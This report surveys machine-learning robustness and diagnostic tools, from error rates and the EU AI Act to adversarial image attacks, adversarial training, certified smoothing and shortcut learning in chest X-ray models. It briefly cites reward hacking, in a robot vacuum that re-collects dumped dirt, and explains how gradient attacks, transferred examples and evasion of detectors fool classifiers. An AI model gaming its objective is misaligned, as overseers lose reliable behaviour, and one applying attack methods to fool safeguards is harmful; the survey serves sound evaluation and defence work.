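# Diagnostic and Robustness Tools for Machine Learning: How They Work and How Far They Reduce Harm

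## What the tools are and how they could reduce harm

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program, called a model, learns to make predictions from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks, hospitals, police forces and carmakers use such models, and a wrong prediction can injure people, cost them money or put them under suspicion. Researchers have proposed two kinds of technical remedy. Diagnostic tools are tests, audits, explanation methods and monitors that show how and where a model fails. Robustness methods are meant to keep a model working when its inputs differ from the examples it learned from, whether by accident or because someone is trying to fool it. One of the best known is adversarial training, in which engineers add deliberately altered inputs to the examples so that the model learns to resist them. Whether either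 kind of remedy reduces harm also depends on factors such as who repairs the fault and what people do with the model's output.

### How a model learns and how it goes wrong

In an invented example, a gas company wants to know which of its customers' boilers are dangerous. It gathers records of past inspections. Each record contains facts about a boiler (age, make, pressure readings) and a label, which is the quantity the model has to predict. Here the label is whether the inspector found a dangerous fault. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The engineers keep some records out of training and test the finished model on them. If it does well, the company starts using it on boilers that nobody has inspected yet.

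A good result on that test shows only that the model can cope with more of the same, because the held-back records come from the same company, years and inspectors as the rest. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe a common consequence, which is that models perform well in development but poorly once in use. They also define robustness in a way that a tester can apply. The tester specifies a range of changes to the inputs and a tolerated loss of performance, and the model is robust if no change in that range causes a larger loss. One simple score is accuracy on the altered data divided by accuracy on the original data, so a model that drops from 95% to 76% scores 0.8.

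Some of the harm that models do comes from ordinary errors. Even on familiar boilers, the model will miss some faults and raise some false alarms. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, causes more errors. The company might expand into a colder region, or a manufacturer might redesign a valve. A model can also have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. The resulting errors often come without warning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which does very badly on noisy ones yet often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers.

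People also cause failures on purpose. A landlord could try to avoid paying for repairs by entering false pressure readings chosen to make the model pass the boiler. Researchers call a deliberately altered input like this an adversarial example, and the alteration is often slight. Someone with access to the training records could instead add false ones.

A badly chosen label causes harm even when the data doesn't shift and nobody cheats. Suppose the company has few inspection records and trains its model on customers' complaints instead. The model could then predict complaints perfectly and still overlook dangerous boilers in the homes of people who never complain. Developers often have little choice about using such stand-ins because many of the things they want to predict are hard or impossible to measure directly, according to the *Roadmap for Research on the Human Impact of Machine Learning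 Applications* (2022) from CASMI, a safety research centre at Northwestern University. Making the model more robust would only make it predict the wrong thing more reliably.

Finally, an operator can misuse a model that works. The gas company might use the model's scores to drop customers with old boilers instead of sending them an engineer, and an accuracy test would not detect this.

### Counting the errors

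The boiler model gives each boiler a score, and the company sends an engineer to any boiler that scores above a threshold it chooses. At that threshold, sensitivity is the share of dangerous boilers that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound boilers that it flags. Suppose 1% of 10,000 boilers are dangerous, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

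| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous boilers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound boilers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Both rates sound good, yet only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, about 15%. Engineers would visit six or seven homes for each dangerous boiler they found. The general formula, with *p* for the share of cases that are bad, is

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

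When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. This model classifies 94.95% of boilers correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly.

The formula also shows why a figure from one place may not hold in another. In a district of old housing where 10% of boilers are dangerous, the same model with the same two rates would produce 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms would be correct. Raising the threshold in the first example might cut the false alarms from 495 to 99 but lower sensitivity to 70%, which would leave 30 dangerous boilers in place instead of 10. A diagnostic tool can show this trade-off but cannot determine which setting is better, because that depends on how much worse a gas leak is than a wasted visit. *Unsolved Problems in ML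 Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) calls for warning systems with high sensitivity and few false alarms, because repeated false alarms wear out the people who have to respond.

Calibration is how closely the predicted risk matches how often the event happens. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. If the boiler model doubled every risk, the boilers would stay in the same order and the company could catch just as many by moving the threshold. But an engineer who read a score of 40% as the actual risk would not know that the risk was only 20%.

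### Who asked for this research

Engineers tested models long before anyone spoke of AI safety, but in the mid-2010s researchers began to present robustness and diagnosis as a programme for preventing harm. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter that drew over 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the research that the signatories supported. It lists four areas for computer science: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against manipulation, and control, meaning people can still correct a system after it starts running.

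They explain why proving something about a model doesn't guarantee that it is safe. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, as under distribution shift, or if ψ is the wrong requirement, as with a badly chosen label. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to collect as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container on the floor and collects the same dirt again.

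In 2016, Amodei and colleagues, who worked mainly at Google Brain and OpenAI, narrowed the subject to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They described five problems. Three concern the objective: side effects, reward hacking (a system uses a trick to meet its goal literally but not as intended) and goals that take too many resources to check often. The other two, safe exploration and distribution shift, concern learning. They said a model should often perform well on data that differ from its training data, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

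One standard method reweights the training examples to resemble the new data. Each example gets the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), where *p*₀(*x*) is how common a type of input *x* was in training and *p*\*(*x*) is how common it is in use. If old boilers make up 10% of the gas company's records but 30% of the boilers in a new city, each old boiler in the records counts three times. This works only if an old boiler is as likely to be dangerous in the new city as in the old one. Amodei and colleagues call that assumption very strong and untestable. They worry more that it is untestable, because a model that relies on it can fail without anyone noticing. The weights also become very unstable when the two sets of data differ a lot, which is when the method is most needed.

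Their list drew criticism for focusing on the design process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched each of three problems from the list with a real case and looked for aspects of the failures in those cases that such frameworks do not adequately address.

By 2021 the programme had expanded to cover some of what the accident framing left out. Hendrycks and colleagues divided it into robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values which are hard to specify) and systemic safety, which covers wider hazards such as cyberattacks. They included catching malicious users as well as faults under monitoring, and noted that these users have good reason to try new methods to avoid detection. They also argued for starting safety work early, citing an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development.

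The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is the most practical of the four agendas and in places the most pessimistic. It lists ten research gaps, including better data requirements, test sets that record how severe each kind of failure would be, ways to detect shortcuts, and calibration for complicated predictions such as the future path of a cyclist. The report found that the leading methods for mathematically verifying neural networks had worked on small image collections but were orders of magnitude short of handling the perception models then in use. It also found that most machine learning research evaluates the model alone, usually for accuracy on one task, and that hardly any methods exist for evaluating a whole system in the setting where people use it. Whole-system evaluation is the part of the programme closest to the harm, and a decade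 after the open letter it was also the weakest.

### Robustness as a legal requirement

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires "high-risk" systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of such systems, including software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. They must also make systems "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

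None of this is binding yet. The Act's general starting date was to be 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

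Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Those standards matter more than usual because the article contains no numbers. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) object that it sets general aims without metrics or thresholds for what is acceptable. They argue that robustness has no definite meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances it must withstand, and that the answers differ between a self-driving car and an epidemic forecast. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) add that the Act leaves key terms undefined and regulates whole systems, whereas researchers mostly measure models. They interpret its robustness rule as covering accidental causes and its cybersecurity rule as covering deliberate ones.

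Providers still have no official standard for how robust a system must be. The AI Act's drafters deliberately left that detail to standards bodies, which is defensible because a single law covering surgical robots and credit scores could hardly set one error rate for both. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

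### From a tool to less harm

A diagnostic or robustness tool prevents an injury or a loss only if several steps succeed in turn. The tool has to find the fault. Someone then has to fix it, which takes money, authority and access to the model, and buyers often lack access because the seller keeps the model's workings secret. The fix has to keep working in use, after the data have shifted again. People then have to act on the better output, and their action has to change the outcome. A correct alarm about a boiler, for example, does little good if the company has no engineer to send.

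Losses at each step compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool finds 80% of a model's faults, developers fix half of those, and 70% of the fixes last. This removes 28% of the harm (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28), assuming that every fault does equal harm and that people act on every improved output with full effect. If they act on only 60% of the improved outputs, the figure falls to about 17%.

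In the same calculation, with the other numbers back at their starting values, a diagnostic tool that found every fault would raise the 28% to 35%. Getting developers to fix 80% of the faults they already know about would help more, raising it to 45%. The real proportions are rarely known and surely differ from case to case, so nobody should apply these figures to an actual system. A fix can also cause harm, which has to be subtracted from the total. For example, a lower threshold may catch more dangerous boilers but also send engineers to hundreds of sound ones.

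### Five levels of evidence

Studies of these tools measure different points along this path, and readers can easily mistake a result at one point for a result further on. To avoid this, this report separates results into five levels.

1. A benchmark score is performance on a fixed set of test cases. The boiler model flags 90% of the dangerous boilers among the held-back records.
2. External validation tests the model on data from places or times that played no part in building it, such as another company's inspections.
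3. Simulated decisions go a step beyond predictions. Researchers work out what would have happened had the company followed the model last winter, or they give engineers past cases and see whether the model improves their choices. No customer's safety depends on the answer.
4. Observed behaviour in live use covers what the model and the people around it do once it is running: how many alarms it raises, how many are right, how many the engineers follow up.
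5. Measured outcomes for people are changes in what happens to them, here fewer poisonings and explosions.

The National Academies distinguish between evaluating a model and evaluating a system in its setting. The first two levels of this scale roughly correspond to evaluating a model, and the last two to evaluating a system in its setting.

A higher level means that a study measured something closer to harm, not that the study was good. If poisonings fall by a fifth in the winter after the company adopts its model, the weather may be the reason, and ruling that out would require a comparison with similar districts that did not use the model. A careful external validation can be more informative than such a before-and-after count. A level 5 result can also show that a tool made no difference.

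## Image classifiers and deliberately altered inputs

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Most are neural networks, which pass a picture's colour values through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts numbers in the network called weights. Research in this area often uses three public collections of pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats and ships) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand categories). Mistakes on these pictures are harmless, but the same kind of network can read road signs or screen uploads for banned material, where mistakes can cause harm and someone may want to cause them deliberately.

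### A change too small to notice

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it to a wrong category of their choice. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an optimisation routine that gradually adjusts the pixels. It worked on every network and picture they tried. They altered a random set of photographs so slightly that the changes were hard to see, and a well-known ImageNet network classified all of them as ostriches.

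Random noise reduces accuracy far less than deliberate changes do. When the researchers added so much noise to images of digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

The altered pictures also fooled networks they were not designed for. In one pair of small networks, digits altered to fool one network fooled the other 20% of the time, while random noise 1.5 times as large never did. An attacker can therefore train a similar network and use it to design altered pictures, without access to the target.

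### Why it works

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" among the possible pictures, which random sampling almost never hits. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Some models multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If an attacker shifts every input to such a model by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total grows by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 3,000 colour values, so with an average weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, the total grows by about 3. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.05.

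Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient of the model's error to find which direction to move each colour value to increase the error. It then moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step. On MNIST, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

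The evidence that the attack works is stronger than the evidence for the explanation of why it works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks respond less linearly along the direction of the attack than along random directions, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause is in the data, because pictures contain faint patterns that people can't see but that do help predict the category. With two categories coded as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*), for a picture *x*, is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. A network trained only for accuracy will use any useful feature, and an attacker can then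 reverse the ones that aren't robust.

In one experiment, researchers took each CIFAR-10 training picture, picked a category at random, and altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that category. They then changed the label to match. To a person, the new labels would seem unrelated to the pictures, with a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog". Yet a new network trained on this set correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

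Traces of the visible features might have leaked into the new labels. In a harder version, the researchers gave all pictures of one category the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible features would lower its test score. It still scored 43.7%. I find it hard to see how that could happen unless the invisible patterns carry real information.

Fragile features do not fully explain adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights rather than patterns in the data. Removing a bug might not reduce the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures, but removing useful features often will.

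### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried training on altered pictures. When they gave altered and original digits equal weight in training, the error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left it between 86% and 91%. But this attack, which took only one step, was weak. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that with larger permitted changes, networks trained against it learned to handle only that attack and had no resistance to one that took several steps.

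They restated the task as a contest between an attacker and a trainer:

choose weights θ to minimise the average of [ the maximum of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) over all changes δ of size at most ε ].

*L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker picks the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible for each picture, and the trainer picks the weights that keep the average of those worst cases low. "Size at most ε" means here that no colour value moves by more than ε. In practice, training repeats this routine:

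1. Take a batch of pictures and shift each colour value at random within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient and move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit, then repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and take the next batch.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3%, and took seven steps of size 2. Each weight update therefore needed about eight gradient computations instead of one.

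The formula gives a guarantee only if step 2 finds the worst change, and Mądry and colleagues could not prove that it does. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures, and the final losses for each picture were nearly the same. This is good evidence that attacks of the same type won't do much better, but it doesn't rule out that a different type could.

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of pictures correctly under their hardest attack. On unaltered pictures its accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Small networks trained against the strong attack put every picture in one category. On MNIST, accuracy under attack dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded the limit used in training.

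### Randomised smoothing

Certified robustness rests on a proof, rather than on the failure of every attack tried. The National Academies' criticism that verification methods can't handle large perception models applies to methods that analyse the network's inner workings. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this difficulty by using only the network's outputs. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them all and returns the most common answer.

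Let σ be the strength of the noise, *p*A the probability of the most common answer and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(*p*A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*p*B) is −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

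The proof relies on the fact that if an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies around it shifts too, but most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues considered all the networks that give the top answer 90% of the time on the old cloud, and worked out which would do worst on the new one. In this example, a shift of 0.3 could lower the 90% to about 75% at worst, so the top answer keeps its majority. A shift of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

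The size of a change here is its ordinary geometric length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. With each value scaled from 0 to 1, the certified radius of 0.64 allows a change of 163 levels out of 255 in one value, or about 5 levels in each of a thousand values. This is small for an ImageNet picture, which has some 150,000 values. Changing all of them by 4 levels, a common limit in ImageNet tests, gives a length of about 6.1, more than nine times the certified radius.

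Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, where certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right with a guarantee up to the stated radius:

| Noise σ | Accuracy on untouched pictures | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
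| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because nobody can compute *p*A and *p*B exactly for a neural network. The method estimates them from a sample of noisy copies, and users can make the chance of error as small as they like by using more copies.

### Defences that only looked strong

Most proposed defences come without a proof, and many of them failed. The reason is how researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Since they can't check every change, they run attacks and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack causes fewer errors, so the score is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

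Some defences raised the score by disabling the attack. Suppose a network rounds its inputs before classifying them. Its output then changes only in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to go in, although the adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem. One of its remedies is to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Researchers call an attack designed for a particular defence adaptive. By 2020 many researchers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences, but *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that Tramèr and colleagues broke many of those defences as well.

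Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public ranking, to make such scores comparable. It runs AutoAttack, a series of four attacks, each of which is tried only on the pictures that withstood the earlier ones. One of the four needs no gradients. The ranking excludes networks with zero gradients, random behaviour or an internal optimisation routine, because no standard test is reliable for them. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks by outsiders.

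Even so, a fixed test can overstate a model's robustness. RobustBench lists a model called MeanSparse, which adds an extra filtering operation to the top-ranked network. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent gain over the original network's 73.71%. An attack adapted to the extra operation lowers the score to 73.10%, which erases the gain. The gain also disappeared on RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred categories.

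### Ten years of progress and its price

Adversarial training has kept improving under this scrutiny. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels per colour value.

| Network | Accuracy on untouched pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Top of the ranking in 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Top of the ranking since 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

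The 2017 figure comes from the team's own attack, and AutoAttack might well have lowered it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the current leader, a very large network, with 300 million extra synthetic pictures (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). It still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). On CIFAR-100, the best network's accuracy under attack is only 42.66%.

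A perfect score may be impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the altered pictures that their network had misclassified, and the people misclassified many of them too. The researchers estimated average human accuracy at about 90%, assuming that people would classify all the other pictures correctly. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that some changes within the limit make a picture hard even for people to classify.

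Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with standard ones. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust under that limit averaged 93.65% on untouched pictures, 5.85 points below the best standard model. The gap was 13 points on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100. Some of this gap comes from older or weaker network designs rather than adversarial training. Compared with standard models of the same or closest design, the robust ImageNet models were 8.5 points less accurate on average.

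The best standard CIFAR-10 model, at 99.5% accuracy, gets 50 out of 10,000 unaltered pictures wrong, while the RobustBench leader gets 632 wrong. Choosing between them requires some idea of how often attacks happen. By a crude calculation that assumes the standard model fails on every attacked picture and all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the pictures. If a mistake under attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the robust model does less harm overall when attackers have altered more than about 1 picture in 1,300.

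### Who attacks, and who defends

These benchmarks assume an unusual attacker, who knows every weight in the network but may only make tiny changes to pixels. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down. Someone trying to upload a banned picture can crop or blur it and try again until a version gets through. Gilmer and colleagues questioned in 2018 whether the research matched realistic threats, and Apruzzese and colleagues later wrote about the gap between research and practice in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Croce and colleagues themselves describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

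*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises the different objection that AutoAttack alters images so heavily at the usual CIFAR-10 limit that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. An operator could then reject the altered images and keep the more accurate standard network. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark but a weak reason to rely on detectors, because Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods in 2017 with attacks designed to evade them.

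People who run machine learning systems seem to worry less about adversarial attacks than about some other problems. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked 30 practitioners to pick their top five problems with models in use. Nine picked adversarial attacks, compared with 19 for silent failure (wrong answers with no warning) and 17 for data unlike the training data. Yet 23 of the 30 agreed that a system should check its inputs for security violations. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through contacts and social media. Many respondents worked on health, fitness or education apps, which probably attract fewer attackers than fraud detection or content moderation. The survey also measured concern rather than actual attacks, some of which respondents may not have noticed.

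Practitioners who want to test a model can download free tools, though few are still under development. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 had gone at least 180 days without a change to their main code, and the owner of one had closed it to changes. They estimated that half of such projects become inactive within about three years and five months. CleverHans, the tool with the most followers, and the code for AutoAttack were both inactive.

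An inactive tool may still work, and its number of GitHub followers doesn't measure how many companies use it. But attacks and software libraries keep changing, so a model can pass an old tool's tests and still fail against a current attack. The best maintained of the 28 tools is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM handed to a Linux Foundation body in 2020. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded some of its development through GARD, a programme on protecting AI from deception. A maintained public toolbox is useful for testing models, but its existence isn't evidence that anyone is safer.

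Defenders of the research can reply that attacks will grow as the stakes rise. Criminals have little reason to compute gradients while cropping a picture works, but that could change once operators block the simple methods and models control more money or access. Attacks that carry over from one network to another make this easier because the attacker doesn't need the target's weights. People already work hard to get past the safeguard classifiers that screen chatbots' requests and answers. Defences also take years to develop. Adversarial training took seven years to improve from 46% to 74% accuracy under attack on tiny photographs.

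This is a good argument for continuing the research and for testing systems that face determined attackers, but a weaker one for using today's robust image classifiers everywhere. These classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary pictures as soon as they are deployed, and they protect only against changes roughly like those they were trained on. An attacker with more at stake would have more reason to try another method.

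All the accuracy figures here, including the certified ones, are level 1 evidence. Attacks reliably expose the fault and adversarial training repairs part of it, but these studies don't show whether this reduces harm in live use. None of them measured how many real attacks a robust classifier stopped after deployment or how many extra mistakes it made.

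## Chest X-ray models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

Image classifiers also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. Researchers have trained neural networks to find signs of disease in chest X-rays, partly to help hospitals that lack radiologists, doctors who interpret these images. Several of these networks did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied their training data but worse on X-rays from other hospitals, because they had learned shortcuts.

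Studies of these models usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

### A pneumonia model tested in Indiana

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a network to detect pneumonia, a lung infection, on images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images, none of which were used in training.

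The first score was high partly because the test mixed images from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

Working back from the published error rates, about 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If every Mount Sinai image is ranked above every NIH image, the chance that a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random image without it is 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital. These ties count half, which brings the AUC to 0.86. The trained network did much worse on images from a single hospital, where it could not use this difference between hospitals. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and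 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Training on a single hospital would not have solved it either, because a network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its ward images every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% on the wards.

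The evidence so far shows only that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a shortcut. The drop in Indiana might have had other causes. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. Mount Sinai images were also labeled as pneumonia when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

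Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the link between hospital and disease. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals differed from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
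| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital more strongly predicted pneumonia, the network scored higher on the hospitals it was trained on and lower in Indiana. The figures in the last column are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the rise in the internal scores is far too large to be due to chance.

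Such a model would raise many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 38 of the 39 Indiana cases, the network trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai data also flagged 77% of the images without pneumonia. Only 1.3% of its alarms were correct, compared with 27.9% in the internal test. Much of that drop occurred because pneumonia was rare in the Indiana data. Even with the internal error rates, only about 3% of the alarms there would have been correct.

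### COVID-19 models and the marks on the film

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays. Few hospitals had published images of infected patients, so developers often took images of patients with COVID-19 from one source and images of patients without it from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly in the combined data.

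DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays to see what they had learned. The training data combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific papers and websites with NIH images from before the pandemic. The models did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. If that means half of their margin over guessing, a nearly perfect AUC would fall to about 0.75. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first collection, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

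The researchers checked two other explanations. Simpler networks had the same gap, so the network's complexity did not cause it. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, which ruled out a difference in what the labels meant as the cause.

They then edited images to test specific shortcuts. They swapped the left or right markers between two X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The swap multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient by about a million and divided the infected patient's odds by about 280. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19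 by about 700.

These edits show the effect on particular images, but not how often a marker determined the model's answer. Other tests showed that the models had also learned some real signs of disease in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that such signs accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed papers from the first nine months of 2020 on detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from X-rays and CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images). The preprint covered 61 studies and the published version 62, and neither found a model of potential clinical use. The University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2* page explains that in some datasets the patients without COVID-19 were children and those with it were adults, so a model could succeed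 by telling children from adults.

Of the 61 studies in the preprint, 47 had tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Another 13 reported external validation, but one of these had inadvertently used its training data for the test. Roberts and colleagues judged the studies' methods and did not run the models, so a model could have been sound even if its paper was poor, but a hospital would still have had no good reason to trust it.

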